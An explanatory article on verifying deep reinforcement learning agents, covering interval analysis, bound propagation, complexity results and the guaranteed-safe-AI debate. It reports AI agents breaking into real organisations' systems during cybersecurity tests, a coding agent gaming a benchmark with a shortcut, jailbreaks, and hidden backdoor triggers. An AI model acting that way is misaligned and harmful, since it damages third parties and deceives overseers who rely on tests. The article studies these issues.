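# Why static guarantees are hard to obtain for deep reinforcement learning agents that run for a long time

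## What do static analysis, deep reinforcement learning and long-lived programs mean?

Static analysis derives facts about all runs of a program without running it. Engineers use it to show, before software goes into service, that no input can make the software divide by zero or write past the end of its memory. Deep reinforcement learning produces software by trial and error. A training algorithm lets a neural network choose actions, scores the results, and adjusts the network's internal numbers so that better-scoring actions become more likely. Researchers have applied the method to video games, robots and high-altitude balloons. Some of the jobs that suit it have no natural end, such as managing traffic on a computer network or heating a building.

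People who deploy such an agent would like the kind of guarantee that static analysis gives for ordinary programs. This is hard to get for three separate reasons: the agent's behaviour is encoded in learned numbers, its environment responds to its actions, and it may never stop running. An argument that conflates these reasons tends to prove less than it seems to.

### What an analyser proves about five lines

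Take a small program that a person wrote by hand:

```
def share(x):
    x = min(max(x, 0), 10)
    a = x + 2
    b = 10 - x
    return 100 / (a + b)
```

The second line forces x into the range from 0 to 10. Suppose the owner wants to know whether the division can fail because a + b is zero. Running the program with x = 3 and x = 7 answers the question only for those two values. A static analyser can instead replace the unknown number with an interval and calculate how each line changes it. After the second line, x lies in [0, 10], whatever the caller supplied. So a lies in [2, 12], b lies in [0, 10], and their sum lies in [2, 22]. That interval excludes zero, so the division is safe for every possible input. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (Landers and Doryab, 2023) introduces the technique with much the same arithmetic, using the function x + 2 to turn an interval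 [l, u] into [l + 2, u + 2].

"The sum is never zero" is a specification, a precise statement of what the program may do. Another is "the result never exceeds 20". This is also true, because the x in a and the x in b cancel, so the sum is always 12 and the program always returns about 8.33. But the intervals only show that the sum is between 2 and 22, which puts the result between about 4.5 and 50. The analyser therefore can't confirm the specification, and it warns about a fault that does not exist.

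The false alarm comes from over-approximation. The intervals contain every value a real run can produce, but they also allow combinations that no run produces, such as a = 2 with b = 0, which would require x to be 0 and 10 at once.

An analysis is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Interval analysis is sound because a property that holds across the whole interval holds for every value inside it. An analysis is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the system is safe. Interval analysis is not complete, because it will never confirm the limit of 20, however long it runs. A finer method that records the relation between a and b would remove the alarm but would need more computation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that raises an alarm about every program is sound, but such a tool is useless.

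Static analysis is routine for hand-written code, even code that runs for a long time. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a NASA paper on flight control by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, describes a tool that engineers applied to the code of the Deep Space 1 probe, Mars Pathfinder and the Mars Exploration Rovers. The tool checked hundreds of thousands of lines in under half an hour. The paper describes false alarms as a continuing problem. The faults it lists, such as uninitialized variables, buffer overruns and unreachable code, are mistakes in almost any program. A specification such as "the aircraft stays level" is different because it concerns the software's effect on the world.

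### From a score to a policy

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, step by step. At each step it receives the current state, or an observation of part of it, and selects an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the observation is the picture on the screen and the actions are joystick and button inputs. A common reward is +1 whenever the score rises. (Control engineers call the environment the plant.)

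The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to its next action. Some policies return probabilities and draw the action at random. Training looks for a policy with a high expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Below, "agent" means the policy together with the code that runs it step after step.

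For a tiny problem, the policy can be a table with a row for every state. The game of Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ states by Landers and Doryab's count, far too many for a table, so *deep* reinforcement learning uses a neural network with many layers instead. Each unit of the network, called a neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual choice is ReLU, defined as max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. For example, a neuron with inputs x and y and weights 2 and 8 computes t = 2x + 8y and outputs max(0, t). A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the output within each region is a linear formula.

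Training sets the weights. In deep Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, the network estimates a value q(s, a) for each action a in state s, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest value. After a step that earned reward r and led to state s′, the algorithm adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap

[(r + γ max q(s′, a′)) − q(s, a)]²

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. A programmer writes this formula. Nobody writes a line saying "when the ball comes from the left, move left". If the agent behaves that way, it does so because of where the weights ended up.

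### A game that ends and a job that does not

Most research agents run in short episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), a set of Atari games rebuilt for experiments on agents, treats one game as an episode, and its sample code stops a trial when the player dies or a step limit runs out. The environment then resets, which clears any odd situation that had built up.

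A network congestion controller has a different life. It is the part of a computer's networking software that decides how fast to send data: it observes delays and lost packets, then raises or lowers the rate. Give that job to a learned policy on a server and there is no final whistle. At ten decisions a second, ninety days of service come to about 78 million decisions. The surrounding program is tiny:

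```
obs = environment.reset()
while True:
    action = policy(obs, weights)
    obs = environment.step(action)
```

A policy and its environment form a closed loop, in which each step's output is the next step's input. The controller's sending rate affects the delays it observes a moment later. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that a policy in such a loop can withstand small disturbances at every step and still end up somewhere unsafe, because errors compound over many steps.

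Any claim about such an agent therefore needs a horizon, the number of steps over which the claim is supposed to hold. Seventy-eight million steps is a long horizon, but it is finite. Claiming that a property holds forever raises questions that, for programs in general, no algorithm can answer in every case. Running for months does not in itself require such a claim, though people may want one for a controller with no planned end date.

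### The argument from the weights

The four lines above could run a congestion controller, a Breakout player or a robot arm. This is the basis for the argument examined here, which is that static analysis works on program text, but a learned agent's text is short and the same for every agent, and its behaviour lies in the weights. On this argument, static analysis cannot establish anything useful about the behaviour, so testing is the only option.

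*Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002), a NASA report on neural networks for flight control, says that checking the code concerns the network software "rather than the training", and recommends ordinary code testing for that software. For what the network has learned, the report relies on other checks, such as comparing the network's outputs with known correct values.

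*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared two measures of test coverage on networks that classify images, detect malware or steer cars. Code coverage is the share of the program's code that a test executes, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output rises above a threshold. For most of the systems tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. This is because a typical network sends every input through the same multiplications, whereas different inputs to a hand-written program take different branches.

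In the same year the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy turned the point into a slogan with his essay *Software 2.0*, which contrasts instructions that a programmer writes with programs that an optimisation process produces "in the weights of a neural network". A year later *Toybox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group as the 2019 one, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. It called agents "learned software" and black boxes, and concluded that people must be able to test them. It did not discuss static analysis or argue that testing is the only option.

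The premise about weights is correct but limited. Tosch and colleagues trained ten copies of each Breakout agent with identical code and different random seeds, and one seed produced an agent that played very badly in every trial. Reading the shared code could not have identified that agent.

This argument shows that an analysis that leaves out the weights can't certify the behaviour, but not that static analysis has nothing to report. Once training stops, the weights are fixed numbers, as much a part of the program as the 2 and the 10 in the five-line example, and a tool can read them. Interval arithmetic works on a weighted sum and a ReLU as easily as on x + 2. By 2020 there was a university lecture on the subject, Urban (2020), *Static Analysis of Neural Networks*. Karpathy's essay even lists properties that should make a network easier to analyse. It consists mostly of matrix multiplication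 and ReLU, and every pass through it takes the same amount of computation, so an accidental infinite loop inside it is almost impossible. The endless loop is in the four lines of ordinary code around the network.

### What the code alone gives away

The tool DRLinter shows what an analyser can do without the weights. In *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs*, Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues (2021) identified 27 real faults of 11 types from 761 questions and bug reports on the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub. Some programs never reset the environment after an episode, and others update the wrong network. One developer trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart but left out exploration, the random actions through which an agent discovers better moves, and the reward got stuck at a mediocre level. Of the 19 practitioners who answered the team's survey, 63% had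 encountered missing exploration and rated it both serious and hard to fix.

DRLinter parses a training program into a graph. The nodes stand for parts that a deep Q-learning program should have, such as a step that starts the environment, a step that advances it, the network, and the exploration rule. Each detection rule describes a defective pattern. For example, one rule fires when the node for starting the environment is not directly followed by a node for advancing it. A check takes under two seconds.

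The tool found all the faults that the team planted in 15 programs. On six real faulty programs, it found 75% of the faults (its recall), and every fault it reported was real (100% precision). This sample is small. It also came from the same collection of bug reports that the team used to derive its fault types, so the figures probably overstate the tool's accuracy a little. The tool covers only deep Q-learning programs written with two particular libraries.

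In one program with two faults, DRLinter reported a badly chosen exploration rate but missed a wrong activation function (the function that a neuron applies to its weighted sum), because its graph leaves out the structure and parameters of the network. A richer graph could fix that, but the tool would still examine the training program. If a faultless training program runs twice and produces one careful agent and one reckless one, DRLinter's report is the same for both.

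### An agent with one variable

An agent small enough to work out by hand makes the point exact, and it will serve for the harder questions too. Its state is a single number x, say the distance between a sending rate and its target. The policy is a network with two ReLU neurons, and its output is the correction u:

u = 0.5 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(−x)

The environment subtracts the correction, so that the next state is

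x′ = x − u

The agent starts anywhere in [−1, 1], and a state is unsafe when |x| exceeds 2. The specification is that no run, however long, reaches an unsafe state.

From x = 1, the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the correction is 0.5 and the next state is 0.5. From x = −1, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so the correction is −0.5 and the next state is −0.5. The correction u is always half of x, so the state halves at every step (1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on).

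Exchanging only the two output weights, 0.5 and −0.5, makes the correction point the wrong way, so the state grows by half at every step. Starting from 1, it goes to 1.5 and then to 2.25, which is unsafe. The program text stays the same, so an analyser that reads the text and ignores the weights must return the same verdict on both controllers. If the analyser is sound, that verdict cannot be "safe".

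## Why want a proof about an agent that can be tested?

An agent can be tested with little preparation by running it in a simulator and counting failures. But each run of the one-variable controller tests only one starting point, and the interval [−1, 1] contains infinitely many. A one-line proof covers them all: wherever the state starts in the interval, it halves at every step, so it never leaves.

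Few agents can be verified with a one-line proof, and a proof usually takes far more work than a test. The argument for doing that work is that a proof can cover cases that tests miss.

### The runs nobody tried

A test suite can accept a program that violates its requirements in some run that the testers' model of the environment allows, often because nobody tried that run. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this simplest kind of miss the "evaluation gap". A sound proof closes the gap because it covers every run the model allows.

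The gap matters most when somebody is looking for the bad input. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. It also notes that an attacker can plant a trigger in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not know it. Random testing would almost never find such a trigger, but the attacker can use it whenever they want.

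### A failure rate of one in a million

Without an attacker, a small failure rate may sound good enough. Suppose each decision goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. One decision is fine with probability 1 − p, and all T decisions in a run are fine with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

If p is one in a million and T is one million steps, then (1 − p)^T is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. At ten decisions a second, a million steps take just under 28 hours. Ninety days of service involve about 78 million decisions, so the owner should expect about 78 failures. Keeping the chance of any failure over those ninety days to 1% would require p to be about one in 7.7 billion.

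A tester who ran the one-in-a-million agent for ten hours would have about a 70% chance of seeing no failures. The tester can use such a run to calculate an upper limit on p, but getting a limit as low as one in a million takes a very long run.

Failures tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because consecutive steps put an agent in similar states. If they came in bursts of a thousand steps, each lasting a hundred seconds, the same average rate would mean one burst per billion steps. The chance of meeting one in the first million steps would then be about 0.1%, instead of the 63% calculated by assuming independence. Dependence can also raise the chance of failure, because p may climb during a run as the agent moves into states it handles badly.

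The formula still gives an upper bound. If the chance of failure at each step is at most p *whatever happened before*, then the chance of a failure within T steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^T. But a test that visits only familiar states can't establish such a p.

### Where the agent takes itself

A policy, as Marzari and colleagues put it, "actively shapes the state distribution it encounters", whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph it receives next. Suppose the congestion controller sends slightly too fast. A queue builds up, and the next observation contains a longer delay than any in the training data. The network's output may be slightly worse for a delay it was never trained on. If so, the queue grows further, and the next delay is even further outside the training data.

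The environment may also adapt to the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. This suggests a failure rate below about one in a million miles if conditions stay the same. But human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, which could make the estimate wrong. Some drift of this kind is likely over a long horizon.

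Training episodes are also shorter than deployment. Suppose the one-variable controller has slightly wrong weights, so that the correction is −0.001x and the state grows by 0.1% at every step. Starting from 1, the state is about 1.22 after 200 steps. If training episodes last 200 steps, none of them contains an unsafe state. In deployment, the state passes the limit of 2 at step 694, a little over a minute after the start, although no single decision looks like a mistake. A longer test would reveal the fault, but if the state grew by one part in a million per step, the failure would come after about 19 hours.

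In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) say that a system is truly safe only if it avoids danger however long it runs. They add that a proof covering unlimited time also shows whether the agent has learned a strategy that works beyond the length of its training episodes.

### When the test does the damage

A simulator may be inaccurate. Testing an agent where it will work avoids that problem but exposes the place to the agent's mistakes. This risk is obvious with a car, and in 2026 the same kind of exposure happened by accident with software.

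Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models, working as agents, broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test's fictional scenario, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

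Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents it covered as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they took them for part of the exercise. After a fuller analysis, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, finding that the models had tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything.

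Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the behaviour, because none of its security exercises had combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no intended solution inside its scope. The company later rebuilt the most serious incident as a simulation. The model originally involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. Simulating the setting makes a test safe but can also make it unrepresentative. The newer models took the action only after stating that the setting was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems.

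*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists confining an agent to approved systems among the properties that formal verification could ensure. Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented the incidents. But a proof about the network the testers meant to build would not have applied to the misconfigured one they were running.

### How much to ask of proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI to provide safety guarantees like those society expects for aircraft and nuclear plants. Their proposal, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its environment, a *specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The result may be a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. They compare AI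 today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-author, went further in his talk *Provably Safe AI* and proposed making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it has at least quantitative safety bounds.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the world. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software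 would leave the other 80%.

Guarantees look even harder to obtain in biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus harms people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for twenty minutes. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, answered in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that nobody had promised a failure rate of zero, and that a world model need not be exact but only an over-approximation of the real environment. On this view, one could rule out an infectious virus by checking whether any of its proteins can get it into a human cell, although the check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, also a co-author,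 suggested a weaker guarantee, that a DNA synthesiser provably makes only sequences on an approved list. This is far easier to prove than that a given piece of DNA is harmless, mainly because whoever draws up the list has to decide which sequences are harmless.

The halving controller shows what Ammann's argument gains. So far its environment has obeyed x′ = x − u exactly. Suppose that the real network responds more or less strongly than this, so that x′ = x − ku for some unknown k, which may change from step to step. Since u is half of x,

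x′ = (1 − k/2) x

and |x| never grows as long as k lies between 0 and 4. One short proof now covers a whole family of environments, and nobody has to measure k precisely. If k is 5, however, the state runs 1, −1.5, 2.25, and the controller fails with its proof intact.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that the proposal has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that k stays below 4. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems in general, since a policy verified under a mistaken model can still be catastrophic. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda, but describes them as still challenging to construct.

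Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least means writing them down. That helps, because a written assumption can be checked, but it may still be false. They state in a footnote that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps supports a probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and n at a million, this bound is only 37%. The arithmetic that counted against testing therefore applies to proofs too, with errors in the model replacing errors by the agent.

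Ammann proposes proving safety over short horizons, monitoring whether the environment still behaves as the model predicts, and switching to a more cautious controller when it does not. A commenter who had attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted called monitoring an excellent idea that would be "entirely pointless" if there really were a guarantee, and dismissed the programme as "vaporware". But monitoring is useful when the guarantee is conditional. If a proof holds for k between 0 and 4, the monitor can check whether k stays in that range. The "vaporware" criticism was a demand for a demonstration, and the defenders did not have one at the time.

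### A correct proof of the wrong thing

A specification can be wrong even when the world model is right. Bacci and colleagues give the example of a car that must never hit the vehicle ahead. An agent that always brakes satisfies this specification but is useless.

Krentsel and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test. It had noticed that the benchmark's values were predictable, so its program regenerated them on demand instead of storing them. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued that proof checkers are much harder to game than tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. But a proof covers all cases only for the requirements that somebody wrote down.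 Here the requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, so a machine-checked proof that the program met them would not have ruled out the agent's shortcut.

Some requirements are hard to write down at all. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of verified software asked how one would specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet. It is feasible to prove that the program itself behaves as intended, but proving that it harms nothing else requires a description of everything else. Automatic translation from plain language does not yet solve this problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that such translation tends to produce well-formed formulas that often do not mean what the author meant. Verifying a plan against such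 a formula risks false assurance.

This objection applies to tests too, since a tester needs a rule for what counts as failure. But unlike a proof, a test in the real environment doesn't need a model of that environment, and a person watching may notice something wrong that the requirements don't cover.

The two camps have since come closer to agreeing on what is hard. Dickson had predicted that AI would help with finding proofs much sooner than with models and specifications. Ammann, in the revised programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) for ARIA, the British research agency that funds work on the proposal, writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still audit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that in late 2025 the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned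 first to cybersecurity, because AI was advancing faster than it had expected. The change delays the demonstration that the critics asked for, but it is not evidence that proofs about physical systems fail, since ARIA's stated reasons concern speed and politics.

Ammann also largely agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of a large model are intractable to reason about. The proposal therefore checks such a model's outputs rather than its weights. But Hatfield-Dodds meant networks with billions of parameters, and a congestion controller's policy can work with a few dozen neurons. Omohundro noted that researchers can already prove bounds on the outputs of simpler networks.

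## Can a single decision of a neural network be checked without running it?

A verifier can check a single decision of a neural network without running it if the network consists of weighted sums and ReLUs. It reads the weights and either proves that no input in a chosen region produces a forbidden output, or finds an input that does. In the worst case, the work doubles with every ReLU. The best tools still solve most competition problems, including some about networks with millions of weights.

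A check of a single decision covers one pass through the network, from one observation to one action. It leaves out how the action changes the next observation.

### The question a verifier answers

Marzari and colleagues use the example of a robot that steers with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The policy receives the distances and the position of the goal, and returns three scores: y₀ for driving forward, y₁ for turning left and y₂ for turning right. The robot takes the action with the highest score. When an obstacle stands directly ahead, the robot must not drive forward.

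Lidar is noisy, so the same obstacle produces slightly different distances each time. The owner therefore defines a region X, which contains every set of readings within some distance of a typical one, say two centimetres per beam. The forbidden region Y contains every output with y₀ ≥ max(y₁, y₂). If f is the policy network, the query is:

Is there an input x in X for which f(x) lies in Y?

A "yes" comes with a counterexample, an input that anyone can check by running the network once. A "no" means that the network does not select "drive forward" for any input in X.

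Such a query can distinguish the two one-variable controllers that have the same program text. Suppose the correction u must be positive whenever x is in [0.1, 1]. In the original controller, the first neuron outputs a value in [0.1, 1] and the second outputs 0, so u is in [0.05, 0.5] and the requirement holds. If the output weights are swapped, u is in [−0.5, −0.05], so every x in [0.1, 1] is a counterexample.

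### Bounds instead of numbers

This calculation is an example of bound propagation, which applies the interval arithmetic from the five-line program to a box of inputs, layer by layer. If the resulting box of outputs does not overlap the forbidden region, no input in X can produce a forbidden output.

Here too, the intervals are often too wide. Take

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

with x anywhere in [−1, 1]. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 1] and the sum lies in [0, 2]. In fact y is just |x|, which never exceeds 1. The intervals allow both neurons to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

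Splitting the input range at x = 0 gives the exact range of y, [0, 1]. If x lies in [0, 1], the second neuron outputs 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. If x lies in [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0 and y again lies in [0, 1].

With many inputs, though, splitting gets out of hand. Halving each of five inputs creates 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels creates 2³⁰⁷² of them. It pays to get more out of each box first, and *linear relaxation* does this by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants. For t between −1 and 1, the line (t + 1)/2 joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph and never falls below it. Using this line for both neurons gives

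y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

without any split. The x cancels because the lines record how each neuron depends on the input, which intervals forget.

Sometimes lines are not enough either. Consider a ramp that rises from 0 and levels off at 0.5:

r = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose the requirement is that r never exceeds 0.6 for x in [−1, 1]. Since r is the first neuron's output minus the second's, an upper bound on r needs a line above the first neuron, such as (x + 1)/2, and a line below the second. Any line a(x − 0.5) with a slope a between 0 and 1 stays below the second neuron. The best choice is a = 0.5, which gives r ≤ 0.75, too loose to prove the requirement even though the requirement is true. After a split at x = 0, both neurons are off in the left half, so r = 0. In the right half, the first neuron outputs x, and choosing a = 1 gives r ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both values are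 below 0.6, so one split is enough to prove the requirement.

*Branch-and-bound* automates this. The verifier calculates bounds for a region and stops if they settle the query. Otherwise, it splits the region and tries again on each part. It can also split on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases, which avoids the 2³⁰⁷² boxes of the picture.

Most of the leading tools work this way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reproduces the developers' descriptions of the tools in an annual contest that began in 2020. The winner, α,β-CROWN, improves its bounds by gradient ascent, a search in small uphill steps, and then branches. In 2025 its developers added a way to discard parts of subproblems early, which could cut the running time by more than half on one family of hard queries. Another tool,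 PyRAT, is complete for ReLU networks, but it may not return an answer before a user's deadline.

### Taking the network apart, piece by piece

Once the on-or-off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network computes a linear formula. Maximizing a linear formula under linear conditions is a *linear program*, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An exact method can therefore check the on-off patterns one at a time.

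Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network small enough to do this by hand and remarks that it is not obvious what the network computes. It has two inputs, a and b, and three ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(0.33a + 0.2b)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.1a + 1.13b)

h₃ = ReLU(1.03a − 1.03b)

y = 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), the network outputs 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79. It seems to return the larger of its two inputs, to within a few tenths.

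Suppose both inputs range over [0, 100] and the output must never exceed the larger input by more than 1. Three ReLUs have eight on-off patterns, but most of them play no part here. The first neuron can never receive a negative value, and the other two can both be off only when a and b are both 0. Three pieces remain:

- When a ≤ b, the third neuron is off and y = −0.0048a + 0.9972b + 0.07. This exceeds b by at most 0.07.
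- When a > b and b is at least a/11.3, all three are on and y = 0.9943a − 0.0019b + 0.07. This exceeds a by at most 0.07.
- When b is less than a/11.3, the second neuron is off and y = 1.0783a − 0.9511b + 0.07. This exceeds a by up to 7.9, when a = 100 and b = 0.

So the requirement fails, and running the network on (100, 0) confirms this with an output of 107.9. None of the three sample inputs lies in the faulty piece. Random testing would also find the fault quickly, since about 3% of the square violates the requirement. But the case analysis also shows that the excess is never more than 0.07 outside that piece, which no number of tests could establish.

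A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so exact tools are designed to avoid checking them all. Reluplex (2017) builds on a standard algorithm for linear programs. It temporarily allows neuron values that break the ReLU rule, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. Marabou extends Reluplex, and Marzari and colleagues classify it as sound and complete.

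Another exact approach hands the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe the translation. Let t be the weighted sum that enters a neuron, y its output, and M a number that t never exceeds in size. The conditions are

y − s = t, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − z), s ≤ Mz

where s is a helper variable and z is a switch that must be 0 or 1. If z = 0, then s = 0 and y = t, so the neuron is on. If z = 1, then y = 0 and the neuron is off. The translation needs a limit M for every neuron, which is available when the owner has put limits on the inputs.

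The problem is hard only because each switch z must be either 0 or 1. If z may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, and the conditions imply y ≤ (t + M)/2. For M = 1, this bound is the slanted line from the relaxation above. Exact and approximate methods therefore start from much the same inequalities, but only exact methods require every switch to be 0 or 1.

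### Why no method is fast on every network

A problem is NP-complete if a proposed "yes" answer can be checked in polynomial time and the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that property. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any such problem. The 2017 Reluplex paper argued that the query about X and Y is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the claim was right but both halves of the proof had flaws.

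The first half of the proof has to show that a "yes" is easy to check. The original argument was to guess a bad input and run the network on it. But inputs are real numbers, and the argument left open the possibility that every bad input needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on, which takes one bit per ReLU, and then solve the resulting linear program. Their 2022 article also derives the limit on the number of digits that the original argument lacked.

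The query is hard because the number of ReLUs can grow. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the query takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. With 20 ReLUs, for example, there are at most about a million linear programs to solve.

The second half has to show that the query is hard, and it does so by disguising a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each clause becomes a small piece of network:

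1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

This equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 otherwise. The sum over m clauses is m exactly when all of them hold, so a verifier that can determine whether the output reaches m also solves the puzzle.

The catch is that a network also accepts an input of 0.5. Three copies of A then add up to 1.5, and so do three copies of "not A", so the network would report that a contradiction can be satisfied. The 2017 proof included a component to exclude such values, but the component let them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

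ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. It is the |x| network from before, shifted. (The Reluplex team repaired this half of the proof too, in a slightly different way.)

Simplifying the network does not help much. The query stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and a single output, and even when every weight is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

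NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a trained policy need not resemble a network built to encode a logic problem. Even those networks can be checked at moderate sizes. The 2026 verification contest included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four tools solved all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

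A user can check a counterexample by running the network once. Independently checking a proof of safety may take far more work, because the proof may have to cover a vast number of cases and the user may have to go through them all again.

### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use smooth curves in place of ReLU. Common choices are tanh and the sigmoid,

σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1)

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. No on-off pattern turns such a network into a linear formula, so the exact method above no longer applies.

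There may be no exact method for verifying networks that use the sigmoid or tanh activation functions. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that exact verification of networks with a set of activation functions that includes these two is equivalent to a problem the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether one still exists when statements can also contain the exponential function. An algorithm for either problem would yield an algorithm for the other, and in 2023 nobody had one.

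The obstacle comes from requiring an exact answer when the output just touches the limit. Suppose a verifier must decide whether the output can reach 0. If it may also answer "yes" when the output only comes within a small tolerance ε of 0, the problem is NP-complete again, as it is for ReLU. That is good enough for most engineering, because an owner who wants a clear margin can accept a false alarm within ε of the limit. Verifiers enclose a sigmoid between straight lines, as they do a ReLU. In the 2026 contest, six tools solved all 72 queries in a set about networks that contain sigmoids.

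### How far the tools reach

Results on the aircraft system ACAS Xu show how much the tools have improved. The system consists of 45 networks that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 ReLUs, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Checking ten properties, some on all 45 networks, takes 186 queries. When researchers first attempted these queries, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the contest allowed 116 seconds per query, and three tools answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Many of the proofs took about two seconds.

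The ACAS Xu results also show how much splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds once, without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. The three tools that answered every query all use splitting.

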